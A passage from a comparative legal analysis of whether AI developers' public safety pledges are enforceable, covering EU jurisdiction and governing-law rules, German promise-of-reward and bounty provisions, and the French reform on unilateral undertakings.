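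In *Petra Engler v Janus Versand GmbH* (2005), the Court of Justice applied the idea to a prize. Ms Engler, who lived in Austria, received a personal letter from a German mail-order company with a "payment notice" attached. The letter gave the impression that she would get her prize if she returned the notice, which she did. It also contained a catalogue and an invitation to try goods without obligation. She ordered nothing, but the Court still classified her claim as contractual under what is now Article 7(1), because the company had written to her in person to induce her to conclude a contract, and she had accepted its conditions and claimed the money.

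However, she could not use the special consumer rules, which at the time covered only contracts for the supply of goods or services. In the earlier *Gabriel* case (2002), a consumer who had received a similar letter did place an order, and the Court let him pursue the prize in his home court along with any claim about the goods. It considered the prize notification "intimately linked" to the order and wanted to avoid having several courts hear disputes about the same relationship.

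The EU later widened the wording of the consumer rules, and the Court considered the new version in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 14 May 2009* (2009), known as *Ilsinger*. In August 2002 Renate Ilsinger, who lived in Austria, received a letter from Schlank & Schick, a German mail-order company, that gave her the impression she had won 20,000 euros. She returned the "prize claim certificate" the next day but received no money, and she sued in her local court that December. She said she had also placed a trial order, which the company denied, but both sides agreed that the prize did not depend on one.

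The Court of Justice accepted that a consumer contract no longer needs obligations on both sides, so the consumer need only accept the trader's offer. But that offer must be firm, and clear and precise enough about its object and scope to create a contractual link. In a prize case, the trader must have clearly expressed its intention to be bound if the consumer accepts, by declaring itself unconditionally willing to pay anyone who asks. Without that commitment, Ms Ilsinger could use the consumer rules only if she had placed an order. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the company's letter made the commitment.

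It added that a letter without such a commitment might still count as pre-contractual or quasi-contractual and could then fall under the general contract rule, which is broader than the consumer rule. A judge could therefore treat a safety pledge as contractual for Article 7(1) but not as a consumer contract.

### How far the prize cases help with a safety pledge

The Court treated Ms Engler's claim as contractual even though the prize companies had no intention of paying. A developer's pledge is at least sincere when published, so denying it the same treatment seems odd. The German Federal Court of Justice read the European case law broadly in a prize case in December 2005. *German Federal Supreme Court affirms Jurisdiction based on Art. 5 Nr. 1* (2006), a note on the judgment, reports that the judges found it sufficient that one person voluntarily incurs liabilities towards another.

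Not every court has followed this approach. One German court classified a prize notification as unfair competition, and hence as a tort. The University of Aberdeen, in its database of European jurisdiction cases, considers that decision wrong in light of *Engler*. The classification may make little difference to a consumer who receives a letter at home, because the tort rule can also lead to her local court. It matters more for a safety pledge, because the tort rule would send the claimant to the place of the harm rather than the place of the promise.

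A claimant would have difficulty showing that the pledge was made "towards another". Schlank & Schick chose Ms Ilsinger, wrote to her by name and invited a reply, whereas a developer that posts a policy on its website does not select a recipient. A court could treat a promise to the whole public as a promise to each member of it, but even Mrs Carlill had to use the smoke ball before she could enforce the manufacturer's public promise. Anthropic's promise to staff and candidates about non-disparagement clauses is the most similar to the prize letters.

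The stricter *Ilsinger* test requires a clear and unconditional commitment. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development does not look like one. Its promise to publish regular Risk Reports is precise enough, but it is in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. The trader must also declare itself willing and the consumer must accept, according to *Renate Ilsinger v Martin Dreschers*, the University of Aberdeen's summary of the case. A claimant who means to rely on the consumer rules should therefore write to the company and accept the pledge before she sues, even though a court may find that the company never invited acceptance.

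A subscriber has a better argument, based on *Gabriel*. If the developer used its safety pledge to sell subscriptions, for instance by printing it beside the price, the pledge is closely linked to her contract. Her local court could then hear a claim about both. The link is weak if the pledge appears only deep in a policy written for specialists.

A claimant can rely on the contract rule to establish jurisdiction even if the defendant disputes that any contract exists, as the Court of Justice held in *Effer v Kantner* (1982). A court that accepts jurisdiction may later hold that the pledge never bound anyone. Something close to this happened to Ms Ilsinger, when the regional court rejected the company's objection to jurisdiction and dismissed her claim on the same day.

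### Whether the contract rules on governing law cover a promise that nobody accepted

Courts in every EU state except Denmark use *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I, to determine which law governs a contract. It applies to "contractual obligations", a term it does not define. Most of its articles refer to "a contract" and "the parties", which suggests an agreement. Article 11(3) comes closest to a rule on one-sided promises, but it covers only the form of a unilateral act relating to an existing or contemplated contract, such as whether the act must be in writing.

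There is still a good case for applying Rome I to a unilateral undertaking. Under its preamble, it should be consistent with the regulation on jurisdiction, and in *ERGO Insurance* (2016) the Court of Justice defined a contractual obligation under Rome I as one that a person freely consents to towards another. This is the same test as in the prize cases, and a promisor who binds itself voluntarily meets it. The alternative is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II, which covers torts, unjust enrichment and a few related subjects. A voluntary promise fits none of these well. Rome II also covers dealings before a contract, but its Article 12 usually leads to the law that would have governed the contract, so the result would often be the same.

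If Rome I applies, the judge decides whether the pledge is binding under the law that would govern it if it were valid, as Article 10(1) requires. This rule stops the parties from arguing under two laws at once. If French law would govern the pledge, the judge asks whether it meets the French conditions for a unilateral undertaking, and if Californian law would, whether there was consideration or reliance.

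Under Article 10(2), a party who denies having consented may rely on the law of its own country if it would be unreasonable to judge the effect of its conduct by the law that would otherwise apply. A Californian developer might argue that posting a policy creates no contract under Californian law and that it could not have expected a different result in France. This argument would be weak for a company that sells subscriptions in France and publishes its policy partly for European regulators.

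Article 1(2)(g) of Rome I excludes the question of whether an executive can bind a company, and national conflict rules often refer it to the law under which the company was formed. A French court might use French law to interpret a chief executive's post on X and the law of an American state to decide whether the executive had authority to bind the company.

### Finding the governing law, article by article

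Article 3 lets the parties choose the law, either expressly or in a way that is clear from the contract or the circumstances. Merely describing how a company complies with Californian and European rules, as OpenAI's governance framework does, is not a choice of either law for disputes with private claimants. If a policy contained a clause choosing Californian law, a claimant could object that Article 3 requires a choice by "the parties" and that she never agreed to it. A court would probably still hold her to the clause, since she cannot easily enforce one part of the policy and reject another.

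If the parties have not chosen a law, Article 4 of the Rome I Regulation determines which law applies. A contract for services falls under the law of the country where the provider has its habitual residence. A free-standing pledge is not one of the contract types listed in the article, so Article 4(2) applies the law of the habitual residence of the party who carries out the "characteristic performance", the performance that gives the contract its character. Only the developer promises anything in a pledge, so the law of the developer's habitual residence governs. A judge can depart from this under Article 4(3) only if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. A promise about a model that the developer will release worldwide has no such connection with France or Germany.

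Article 19 places a company's habitual residence at its central administration. Brussels Ia accepts any of three places as a company's domicile, but only the central administration counts for governing law, because the legislators wanted companies to be able to foresee which law would apply. A claimant can therefore sue an Irish subsidiary in Dublin, where it has its registered office, and find that Californian law applies because managers in San Francisco take all its important decisions. If the promise arose from the operations of a branch or other establishment, or if that establishment must perform it, the establishment's location counts instead.

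When the governing law is American, the judge applies the law of a particular state, because Article 22 treats each territorial unit with its own contract law as a country. Article 20 excludes that state's choice-of-law rules, so a judge applying California law uses its contract rules even if its choice-of-law rules would point back to European law. Article 21 lets a court reject a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own public policy, but a requirement of consideration hardly meets that standard, since it is common to much of the world.

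Article 6 sets a separate rule for consumer contracts. The law of the country where the consumer lives governs the contract if the trader does business in that country or directs its business there, and the contract falls within that business. The parties can choose another law, but the consumer keeps the protections of her home law that a contract may not exclude.

This protection may not include the rule a claimant most needs, the French doctrine of unilateral undertakings, which makes a promise binding because its maker wanted to be bound. French consumer law contains many rules that a trader cannot exclude, but this is probably not one of them, because a promisor can always avoid it by saying that it does not intend to be bound. If the contract validly chooses Irish law, a French subscriber would keep her French protection against unfair terms but could lose the benefit of this doctrine.

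Article 8 protects employees similarly. The law of the country where an employee habitually works governs her contract unless the parties choose another law, and even then she keeps that country's mandatory protections. A researcher in Munich who relies on Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses could therefore argue under German employment law, even if her contract chooses California law. Brussels Ia also allows her to sue in Germany, because she works there.

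### What the terms of service can change

The terms of service for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral may contain a choice of law, a choice of court and the name of the company the customer is contracting with. An adviser needs the version that applied when the customer signed up and any later changes she accepted. Terms can differ between consumers and businesses, and between Europe and the rest of the world. The table sets out the effect of the kinds of clause an adviser may find.

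| Clause in the terms | Consumer living in the EU | Business customer in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Irish law and Irish courts | Can sue at home, and keeps the mandatory protection of her own law | Normally has to sue in Ireland, under Irish law |
| Californian law and Californian courts | Can sue at home, and keeps the mandatory protection of her own law | Californian law applies, and a European court may decline the case |
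| French law and the courts of Paris | Can sue at home, and keeps the mandatory protection of her own law | Normally has to sue in Paris, under French law |
| The law of the customer's own country | Can sue at home, under her own law | Applies its own law, in whichever court has jurisdiction |
| No clause | Can sue at home, under her own law | Can sue at the provider's home or where it receives the services, normally under the provider's law |

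Someone with no account has not agreed to any of these clauses. Even for a customer, a clause about "these terms" may not cover a promise in a separate safety policy. A developer that argues the clause does cover the policy comes close to admitting that the policy is part of the contract.

A consumer can also challenge the clause itself. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon* (2016), an Austrian consumer association challenged a term that applied Luxembourg law to Amazon's contracts with Austrian customers. The Court of Justice held that such a term is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the chosen law applies, because it does not tell them that they keep the mandatory protection of their home law. If a court strikes out the clause, Article 6 applies the law of the country where the consumer lives, including its rules on one-sided promises. A company can avoid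 this by stating in the clause that consumers keep that mandatory protection.

### Claims in tort and unfair competition

A claimant who has suffered harm, or who says the pledge was misleading, can often rely on European law more easily. Under the general rule in Article 4 of Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies. If attackers use a released model to destroy a German hospital's records, German law normally decides whether the developer is liable in tort, even if the developer made every decision in California. Indirect consequences elsewhere, such as a financial loss to the hospital's foreign owner, do not change this. If both parties have their habitual residence in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A judge can also apply the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case.

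Article 6(1) of Rome II subjects unfair competition, including misleading advertising, to the law of the country where the conduct affects competition or the collective interests of consumers. If a developer attracts German customers with a safety pledge that it does not follow, German law governs an unfair competition claim over the pledge. The developer's terms of service cannot change this, because Article 6(4) forbids the parties to choose another law. If the conduct harms only a specific competitor, the general rule on damage applies instead.

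In such a claim, the court decides whether the developer acted wrongfully in publishing the pledge or in breaking it, not whether the pledge was binding as a promise.

### A French consumer against a developer's Irish subsidiary

Suppose a teacher in Lyon pays a monthly fee for a chatbot under a contract with the Irish subsidiary of an American developer. On the subscription page, the subsidiary promises not to release a model whose ability to attack hospitals and power grids exceeds its risk threshold, but it then releases one that does.

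She can sue in Lyon, because she made a consumer contract with a company that directs its business to France and the pledge is closely linked to that contract. If the terms contain no choice of law, or an unfair one, French law governs. If they contain a valid choice of Irish law, the Lyon court looks for consideration. Her subscription fee might count, since the company made the promise while asking her to pay, but she probably could not rely on the French doctrine of the unilateral undertaking.

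Her position is much worse if she has no subscription and has only read the pledge in a policy. She would have to satisfy the *Ilsinger* test to sue in Lyon. If she can't, she can sue in Ireland, where the court would apply the law of the place from which the subsidiary is run, either Ireland or California. Her contract claim would very likely fail under either law because she gave nothing for the promise.

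The outcome also changes if the American parent made the pledge. Her contract with the Irish company does not bind the parent, so she cannot rely on it to sue the parent as a consumer. Article 14 of the French Civil Code might still give a French court jurisdiction, but the court would normally apply Californian law to the pledge because the parent is run from San Francisco.

### A German association against the American parent

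An association in Berlin that campaigns on digital safety sues the parent company, which has its seat in the United States and its headquarters in San Francisco. The association has no contract with the company. It also cannot rely on the consumer rules of Brussels Ia, because an organisation is not a consumer even if its members are. German procedural law therefore decides whether a German court can hear the case. Shares in a German subsidiary could count as assets in Germany, but the association must also show that the case is sufficiently connected to the country, and a policy that applies worldwide is weak evidence of that.

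If the court accepts the case, Californian law applies under Articles 4(2) and 19 of Rome I. The German judges would have to find out its content, usually from an expert, and then apply its rules on consideration and promissory estoppel. The German rules on one-sided promises would not apply, and the association's claim would probably fail unless it had relied on the pledge and suffered a loss.

The association should therefore consider a claim for unfair competition. If the developer used the pledge to win customers in Germany, German law governs that claim, and a German court is likely to have jurisdiction because the effects occur there. In the *Amazon* case, the Court of Justice applied Article 6(1) of Rome II to an association's request for an order against unfair terms, which supports the same approach here. The German rules on collective actions determine whether the association is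 entitled to bring such a claim.

### A Belgian business against Mistral AI

Suppose a software company in Ghent, Belgium, builds a product for hospitals on Mistral's models. Mistral has published the same promise not to release a dangerous model, and the company believes Mistral has broken it.

The company can sue in France, where Mistral is based. To sue in Belgium, it would have to show that the pledge is part of its contract for services and that Mistral provides those services in Belgium, which is debatable for software that runs on servers elsewhere. A valid clause giving the courts of Paris exclusive jurisdiction would rule out a Belgian suit. If the pledge is separate from the contract, *Besix* would also rule it out, because the promise has no geographical limit.

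If Mistral's central administration is in France, even a Belgian court would have to apply French law, unless the parties chose another law in their contract. Mistral both provides the services and makes the promise, so Article 4 leads to French law whether the contract is treated as one for services or as a promise. The consumer rule cannot make Belgian law apply, because Mistral's customer is a business. Suing in Ghent would therefore not give the customer a more favourable law, and it would add a dispute about jurisdiction that the customer could avoid by suing in Paris.

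## Whether German law makes the pledge binding

German law will rarely govern a free-standing pledge, because none of the companies discussed so far is run from Germany, but it can govern a customer's contract with a developer. Where German law applies, section 311(1) of the German Civil Code (BGB) requires a contract to create an obligation by juridical act, unless a statute provides otherwise. The claimant must therefore show either that a statutory exception covers the pledge or that she has a contract containing it.

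### How firm the contract rule is

Bromme (2024), in *Preisausschreiben*, a study of prize competitions, reports that the first draft of this rule expressly declared an unaccepted promise non-binding unless the law provided otherwise. The code's drafters were already allowing a few such promises and wanted to stop anyone from deriving a general principle from them. The final text drops that sentence and simply requires a contract, but Bromme still treats the permitted one-sided acts as a closed list. A person can grant a power of attorney, make a will or set up a foundation alone, but Bromme finds that they can take on an ordinary obligation alone only through a promise of reward or its variant, the prize competition.

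German lawyers have long argued about whether the rule is sensible. Its defenders say that requiring acceptance helps separate binding promises from statements of intent, and that nobody should become a creditor against their will. Philipp Heck replied that the rule restricts people's freedom to arrange their own affairs and fails those who trusted a promise, without protecting any opposing interest. Hans Stoll later denied that an unwanted claim was a serious legal problem. For a safety pledge, Heck and Stoll seem right about the unwilling creditor, since hardly anyone would mind having a right to keep a dangerous model off the market. The concern about statements of intent is harder to dismiss, because safety policies mix promises with goals and descriptions, and a court that did not require acceptance would have only the company's wording to tell them apart.

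Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects people's freedom to shape their own legal relations, and Bromme argues that this includes doing so alone. In his view, the constitution requires agreement only where an arrangement would intrude on someone else's protected rights. This argument would be hard for a claimant to use against section 311(1), because the freedom belongs to a person who wants to bind himself, and the developer in court will be saying that it did not want to. Bromme also accepts that the code currently forbids one-sided arrangements that it does not expressly permit. He gives the example of gifts, where the legislature could have let the donor bind himself by declaration alone but chose to require a contract. His argument would therefore support a request for parliament to change the code much more than a request for a judge to ignore it.

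### Testing the pledge as a promise of reward

Under section 657 of the Civil Code, anyone who publicly announces a reward for an act, in particular for bringing about a result, must pay it to the person who performs the act, even if that person did not act because of the announcement.

The rule is useful because someone who has lost a dog does not know who will find it and so cannot negotiate with the finder in advance. Bromme similarly describes prize competitions as a substitute for hiring a broker or signing separate contracts with everyone who might do the work. The owner's duty arises from his announcement, so a finder who returns the dog without having seen the poster still gets the money. If the code treated the poster as an offer, she would get nothing, because she could not accept an offer she did not know about. According to Max-EuP 2012, she gets nothing under French law. The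 German rule seems fairer, since the owner has his dog back either way.

The table compares three announcements with the elements of section 657.

| Element | "We will not release a model above our risk threshold" | "We will test every model before release" | "We will pay 20,000 euros for a report of a serious safety flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | None | None | 20,000 euros |
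| Act by somebody else | None | None, since the developer does the testing | Reporting the flaw |
| Person entitled | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Whoever reports the flaw first |

A pause or testing pledge meets only the first condition. The developer promises to do something or refrain from something, but it doesn't ask anyone else to act or offer a reward for doing so. No ordinary reader would understand the pledge to mean that greater safety is a reward for subscribing, though a claimant could argue that it does.

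A developer's pledge would come closer to a promise of a reward under section 657 if it promised a consequence for somebody else's act, as in this example: "If an independent laboratory shows that our model exceeds the threshold, we will withdraw it." A reward does not have to be money, so a laboratory that produced the proof could argue that the withdrawal is its reward. But section 657 requires the promisor to give the reward to the person who performed the act, and a withdrawal benefits the laboratory no more than anybody else. The argument is reasonable, but too weak for a claimant to rely on alone.

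A claimant would also struggle to persuade the court to apply section 657 by analogy to pledges without a reward. German judges extend a statute in this way only if the legislature left a gap unintentionally and the interests at stake are comparable. The drafters considered promises in general and decided to keep the exceptions few, so the gap is intentional.

### Who gets the money from a safety bounty

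Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and an AI developer can do the same for flaws in its safeguards. Suppose it announces on its website that it will pay 20,000 euros to anyone who reports a way to make its model plan an attack on a hospital's network. This is a promise of reward, so a researcher who reports such a method can claim the money even if she first hears of the reward a week after reporting it.

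If two researchers report the same method on different days, section 659 gives the whole 20,000 euros to the first, however much work the second did. If their reports arrive at the same time, each gets 10,000 euros. They would have to draw lots instead if the developer had said that only one person would be paid, or had offered something indivisible such as a single computer.

Who counts as first depends on the wording of the announcement. This developer pays for a report, so a researcher who discovers the method in March and reports it in May loses to one who discovers and reports it in April. If the developer had offered the money for the discovery, the March researcher would win, provided she could prove the date.

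Section 660, rather than section 659, applies when two people contribute to a single result, for example when one finds a weakness in the safeguards and the other turns it into a working attack. The developer divides the reward between them at its fair discretion, taking account of what each contributed. It might give 12,000 euros to one and 8,000 to the other. If the division is obviously unfair, a court makes a new one. The developer may withhold payment while the two argue about their shares, but either of them can demand that it deposit the money for both.

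A company may instead hold a contest, with a prize for the best attack submitted by the end of the month. Bromme lists hackathons among the newer kinds of prize competition. Under section 661, such a competition is valid only if the announcement sets a deadline for entries. The promisor or a judge it has named chooses the winner, and the decision binds the participants (*Title 11. Promise of a reward*, an English translation of these sections). The rules on simultaneous performance apply to entries of equal merit. The winner keeps ownership of her work unless the announcement provided for its transfer.

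An adviser should read the programme's terms before relying on any of these rules. A developer can replace the code's rules on dividing the money with its own, and if it makes researchers register and sign a confidentiality agreement, it probably has a contract with them anyway. An announcement of "up to 20,000 euros" does not fix the amount, and a researcher who receives 500 euros would have to show that the developer set the figure unfairly.

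Even a successful bounty hunter can claim only the reward, because the developer has not promised her to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. Section 658 also lets the developer revoke the bounty until somebody has performed the act it rewards.

### Why a false prize notification binds its sender

Section 661a goes further than the promise of reward, because the recipient does not have to do anything. If a business sends a consumer a message designed to give the impression that she has won a prize, it must give her the prize. Max-EuP 2012 classifies this too as a binding one-sided promise.

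The legislature added Section 661a in 2000 to deal with mail-order companies whose prize letters later led to cases before the Court of Justice. Before then, a company that had never meant to pay could answer a consumer's claim by saying that it had promised nothing, often pointing to the small print. Competitors and consumer associations could already act against such letters under unfair-competition law, but this brought the recipient no money. Section 661a removes the company's defence by basing its duty to pay on the impression the letter creates. It also gives companies little reason to invent prizes, since they would have to pay them out.

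Part of this reasoning fits a developer that advertises a safety pledge it does not intend to keep. The developer would also be attracting customers with a statement it knew to be false, and it would be odd to let it escape by admitting it was never serious. But the section does not apply as it stands, because a reader of a safety policy has not been told that she has won anything.

An analogy would face two objections. Unfair-competition law already covers misleading statements to customers, so it is hard to argue that the legislature overlooked the problem. The sanction also suits prizes better than pledges. A company that has falsely announced a prize of 20,000 euros pays that sum to the person who received the letter, whereas an order to keep a model off the market would affect all of the developer's customers, including those who want the model. A pledge that was sincere when published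 and broken a year later fits the section even less, because nobody sent a false message.

### Publication as an offer to the public

Without a statutory exception, the claimant needs a contract. Under section 145 (translated in *Title 3. Contract*), an offer binds its maker unless they have ruled this out. The claimant could argue that the developer made an offer to the public by publishing the pledge.

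Acceptance is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because it does not always have to be declared to the offeror. Under section 151, as translated on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's online collection of statutes, no declaration is needed if common practice does not call for one or if the offeror has waived it. A company that publishes a safety policy does not expect a reply.

Under section 151, the other party need not tell the offeror that it accepts, but it must still accept. German courts usually look for some conduct that shows acceptance. They require less when an offer brings the recipient only advantages, and it may then be enough that she knew of the offer and did not turn it down. A pledge to hold back a dangerous model is an offer of this kind, so a hospital that kept a copy of the policy in its purchasing files could make a good case that it had accepted. Someone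 who first read the policy after the model's release would have no such case, because she could not have accepted the pledge before it was breached.

A promise not to release a model should not need a notary, though a company might also object that section 518 requires one for the promise of a gift. Under section 517, a person makes no gift by merely forgoing a gain for another's benefit, and a company that keeps this promise forgoes the income from the model.

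The more serious question is whether the company made an offer at all. According to a teaching text from Saarland University, an offer needs both definite terms and a recognisable will to be legally bound if the other side accepts, which German lawyers call *Rechtsbindungswille*. Without that will, the statement is at most an invitation to others to make offers.

### How a German judge would read the words

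Section 133 requires judges to look for the real intention behind a declaration and not to cling to its literal meaning, and section 157 requires them to interpret contracts according to good faith and common practice. German courts combine the two and ask how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood the declaration. For a public statement, that person is a typical reader who knows only what any reader could find out. An internal memo describing the policy as a public-relations exercise would not help the company, because section 116 makes a secret reservation irrelevant.

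When someone offers help without payment, German courts decide whether he accepted a legal duty by looking at what is at stake for both sides, including how much the recipient depends on the help and what liability the helper would face. The claimant can argue that a hospital has a great deal at stake and that the developer gains commercially from being trusted. The developer can reply that it received nothing for the pledge, and that the claimant's reading would make it owe a duty to every reader in the world. A bounty does not create this problem, because the company knows in advance how much it will have to pay.

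The developer has the better argument that most free-standing pledges are not binding, and reservations such as Anthropic's "voluntary framework" and "living document" strengthen it. A court could read these reservations as ruling out a binding offer under section 145. It is easier to imagine that the developer intended to be bound by the promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, because that promise is definite and easy to keep, but the same reservations apply to it.

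German labour courts, however, have long enforced an employer's general promise to its workforce, for example of a bonus, as a *Gesamtzusage*. Under section 151, the employees do not have to declare their acceptance. A researcher in Munich could argue that Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses became part of her employment contract in the same way. She would still have to show that the company that employs her made or adopted the promise.

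A paying customer is also in a better position than someone who has only read the pledge, because she already has a contract and only needs to show that the pledge is part of it. *Private Standards between Soft Law and Hard Law*, an article on codes of conduct in Germany, finds that companies usually do not intend such codes to be legally binding, but that the codes gain legal force when companies write them into contracts. For consumers, section 327e also requires a digital product to have the quality, including security, that a buyer can expect given the trader's public statements. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, a subscriber could argue that an untested model is defective. But the rule covers only the product she bought and gives her no right to stop the release of another one.

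### The case for enforcing corporate codes

The legal scholar Anna Beckers argues that courts should take a bolder approach to corporate social responsibility codes, in which companies promise to respect human rights, labour standards or the environment. In *Regulating corporate regulators through contract law?*, Beckers (2016) describes these codes as genuine regulation that companies have started themselves. She finds contract lawyers very unsure how to respond, and wants contract law to specify the rights and obligations that follow when a company adopts a code.

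Beckers (2017), in *Legalization Under the Premises of Globalization*, argues that private law can and should enforce the codes. She takes court decisions, statutory reforms and new kinds of contract as signs that private law is gradually becoming ready to enforce them. Her main reason why it should is that the codes have social potential but also create risks for a globalised society, which private law has to help reduce. She looks mainly to national courts, with arbitral tribunals as a supplement, and accepts that the rules on governing law would also have to change.

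Safety policies resemble the codes she describes. A developer that sets its own threshold for catastrophic risk does work that people would normally expect of a regulator, and it asks the public to trust the result. But her argument also depends on companies filling a gap left by the lack of a global government. That gap is smaller for AI now that California and the European Union regulate frontier models, but it remains where pledges go beyond those rules.

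Larry Catá Backer objects to relying on state law. In a 2017 article, he argues that the formality of law hides a reversal of power between strong enterprises and weak states, and that trying to give corporate codes legal force shows an attachment to the customs of an older order. His objection is weaker when a German court orders a company with assets in Germany to keep its pledge than when a poor country tries to control a multinational.

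Mark Kawakami raised a more practical objection at a discussion of Beckers's thesis. In a talk titled "Not Taking Corporate Codes Too Seriously", he warned of over-legalisation and "crowding out", according to the programme reproduced in *A Lex Mercatoria for Corporate Social Responsibility Codes without the State?* (Backer 2014). Applied to AI, the worry would be that a developer facing lawsuits over its pledges would replace "we will" with "we aim to", or publish nothing, leaving the public with weaker promises. The weight of this objection depends on whether the lost promises would have changed the company's conduct, which nobody can tell from their wording.

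Section 311(1) remains the main difficulty for a German judge. A growing willingness to enforce codes is not a statutory exception, so even a judge who agreed with Beckers would have to find an offer and an intention to be bound. Her argument can decide the matter where the wording is open, but not where the company clearly declined to make a promise.

### What a self-commitment can do for third parties

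Patrick Leyens, a professor of law and economics, starts from existing German law in *Self-commitments and the Binding Force of Self-regulation with Respect to Third Parties* (2017). He asks how a company's commitment to a non-statutory standard can affect people who have no agreement with the company, and distinguishes four ways such a commitment can have legal effect.

A standard may restate a duty that the law already imposes, and German courts have treated the international rules of conduct for skiers this way in accident cases. A standard may also form part of a contract, normally in the version that applied when the parties signed. In 1998, however, the Federal Court of Justice held a producer to the newer version of a technical standard because the change had been announced before the parties made their agreement. A business that advertises its membership of an association owes its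 customers compliance with the association's current rules for as long as it remains a member. If a company simply tells the public that it will follow a standard, Leyens treats that statement as binding only until the company publicly retracts it.

A safety policy on a website belongs to this last group. Leyens draws the category from corporate governance, where listed companies must state each year whether they follow a code of good practice. In two decisions of 2009, the Federal Court of Justice allowed shareholders to challenge the shareholder vote approving the management's conduct because the company had not corrected a false or incomplete statement. Those shareholders could rely on a statute and had a legal relationship with the company. A stranger who reads a safety policy has neither, so the decisions do little to help her hold the developer to it.

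The pledge may matter more to someone who has suffered harm and can claim damages on other grounds. Leyens argues that a business which commits itself to a high standard places itself among the most careful members of its profession, and that courts can judge it by what people expect of that group. If attackers used a released model to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital could cite the developer's policy as evidence of the precautions a careful developer takes. The policy would help define the duty of care, but the hospital would need a separate legal basis for its claim.

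Leyens also addresses the claimant's lack of information. He would leave the burden of proof with the claimant but require the company to explain what steps it took to comply. The developer would have to describe its tests and safeguards first, so the hospital would not have to guess what they were.

One objection is that this would lead to too many claims. Leyens answers that claimants would still need a plausible account of how the breach caused their loss, and would bear the costs of an unsubstantiated case. A second objection is that nobody should have to supply evidence against himself. Leyens replies that German courts already require manufacturers to prove that their production processes were adequate, and that a company which chose to advertise its standards has even less reason to complain.

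Both answers are persuasive for the businesses he mainly has in mind, such as credit rating agencies, whose customers and investors act on what they publish. They are weaker for a developer, because the injured person may never have read its policy. German law also rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by negligence, and a developer may have good reasons not to describe its defences in open court. Even with a full account of the tests, the hospital would have to prove that the attack would have failed if the developer had withheld the model. It could hardly prove this if the attackers had a comparable model from another company.

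## Whether French law makes the pledge binding

Under German law, the claimant needs a contract or a statutory exception. Since a reform took effect on 1 October 2016, the French Civil Code has contained a general provision on one-sided acts, and some French lawyers think it allows a company to bind itself without anyone else's agreement. The provision matters most for Mistral AI, because French law will normally govern the company's free-standing promises if its managers run it from France. It can also matter to an American developer's staff in France, and to French customers whose contracts do not choose another law.

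### What the reform put into the code

The *Ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016* rewrote the French law of obligations. Under the new Article 1100 of the Civil Code, obligations arise from juridical acts, from juridical facts or from the authority of statute alone. A juridical fact is an event or conduct that has legal consequences whether or not anyone wanted them, such as a road accident. An obligation can also arise when someone voluntarily performs, or promises to perform, a duty of conscience towards another person.

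Article 1100-1 defines juridical acts as expressions of will intended to produce legal effects. They may be "conventional", meaning made by agreement, or "unilateral". Contract rules govern the validity and effects of both kinds, so far as they make sense for the act.

The *Rapport au Président de la République* (2016), the French justice ministry's official commentary addressed to the President, uses the phrase *engagement unilatéral de volonté* (unilateral undertaking), which appears in neither article. The ministry explains that the mention of unilateral acts includes this undertaking, which it defines as an act that creates an obligation for its author by the author's will alone.

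A claimant who can rely on this does not have to prove acceptance, but she must still prove that the developer intended its pledge to have legal effects.

### Whether there is now a general rule

The argument for a general rule is that obligations arise from juridical acts, and a juridical act may be unilateral, so one person's act may create an obligation. A textbook published by Ellipses (2021) accordingly treats Article 1100-1 as the basis for recognising unilateral undertakings.

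The argument has a gap, because many unilateral acts do not make their author a debtor. The same textbook mentions wills, which transfer property, and notices and resignations, which end a contract. The word "unilateral" would therefore still apply to many acts even if nobody could take on a debt alone. For this reason, other French writers consider the debate open. They do not think Article 1100-1 shows that a person can always impose an obligation on himself by declaring it, though everyone agrees that he cannot impose one on somebody else that way. In their view, French law allows people to bind themselves alone only in particular cases, such as the promise to perform a duty of conscience.

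The arrangement of the code gives them some support. The title on the sources of obligations has separate parts for contract, liability outside contract and other sources, and none of them contains a set of rules for unilateral undertakings. The special rule on duties of conscience would also seem unnecessary if every serious promise were already binding. The ministry also describes most of the ordinance as codifying existing case law, which had enforced unilateral undertakings only in particular settings.

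These writers still have to explain why the ministry named the unilateral undertaking and defined it. The ministry's report does not bind a judge, and the ministry concedes that lawyers disagree about the exact limits of juridical acts and facts. But the report is good evidence of what the drafters meant by an ambiguous word, and nothing in the two articles contradicts it. The German drafters considered a general rule making unilateral undertakings binding and dropped it, whereas the French drafters believed they were including the unilateral undertaking. A French court could accept a general rule consistently with the code, and on balance it should.

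*Contract*, a comparative study by the Société de législation comparée from before the reform, calls the question "probably more theoretical than practical", because a court can usually find that the recipient accepted by implication. That reasoning is convincing for a promise to one person, but less so for a pledge to the public. Someone who first learned of the pledge after the developer had broken it never accepted anything, and without a general rule she would have to fit her claim into one of the particular cases.

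Even a judge who accepts the general rule must still decide which contract rules suit a promise with only one party. Under Article 1190, a judge who cannot resolve a doubt reads a negotiated contract in the debtor's favour and a standard-form contract against the party who proposed it. A safety policy resembles a standard form because the developer wrote all of it. But the usual reason for reading a standard form against its proposer is to protect someone who had to take it or leave it, and a reader of the policy gave up nothing. A court could therefore reasonably read a doubtful sentence in the developer's favour.

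Article 1304-2 creates another difficulty because it voids an obligation whose condition depends solely on the debtor's will. Anthropic's promise to delay development, for example, depends on Anthropic's own conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold. If French law governed that promise, the company could argue that the promise was void because it could avoid the delay by declining to reach that conclusion. The better answer is that a finding about what a model can do is a judgement on evidence rather than a free choice, provided the court requires the company to make it honestly.

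### What an employer promises its staff

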